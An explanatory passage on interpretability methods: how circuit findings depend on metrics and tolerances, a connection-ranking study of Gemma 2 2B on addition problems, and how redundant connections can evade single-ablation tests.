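In practice, the circuit an observer finds also depends on how they measure success and how much error they allow. Suppose a robot's network assigns a probability of 0.9 to fetching an engineer, and a candidate circuit assigns it 0.6. The circuit passes if the test only requires it to choose the same action, but fails if its probability must be within 0.1 of the network's. Sun cites earlier research that found circuits can be highly sensitive to both choices. The order in which a search tries to remove components can also change the result.

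Sun scores each connection by how much performance changes when that connection alone is removed, which avoids having to decide exactly which connections belong to the circuit. This requires one measurement per connection instead of a search through subsets, and two tasks can then be compared by how similar their rankings of the connections are. Sun did this for Gemma 2 2B on 64 types of addition problem, one for each combination of lengths when both numbers have one to eight digits.

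The number of distinct mechanisms depended on how strongly two rankings had to correlate to count as the same. At a cutoff of 0.4, all 64 types of problem belonged to one family. At 0.6 there were about five families, and as the cutoff approached 1, every type became its own family. Most of the splitting happened between 0.58 and 0.79, so a modest change in the cutoff could change the conclusion from the model having a few ways of adding to it having dozens.

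The five families probably reflect something real. A grouping method that used no cutoff also separated them. One family contained problems whose first number was longer, and another contained problems whose second number was longer. The model's accuracy sometimes differed by more than 20 percentage points between these two orders, although the order doesn't change the sum. This correlation doesn't show that the different mechanisms caused the errors.

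Scoring connections one at a time can also miss redundant ones. If either of two connections is enough to produce a behaviour, removing one changes nothing, so both score zero. An observer could conclude that neither matters, even though removing both would stop the behaviour. Testing every combination of 79,000 connections is impossible, but an observer who suspects a particular group of ten components can test all 1,023 ways of removing one or more of them. Adolfi and colleagues prove that this kind of check stays manageable in large networks as long as the suspected group is small.
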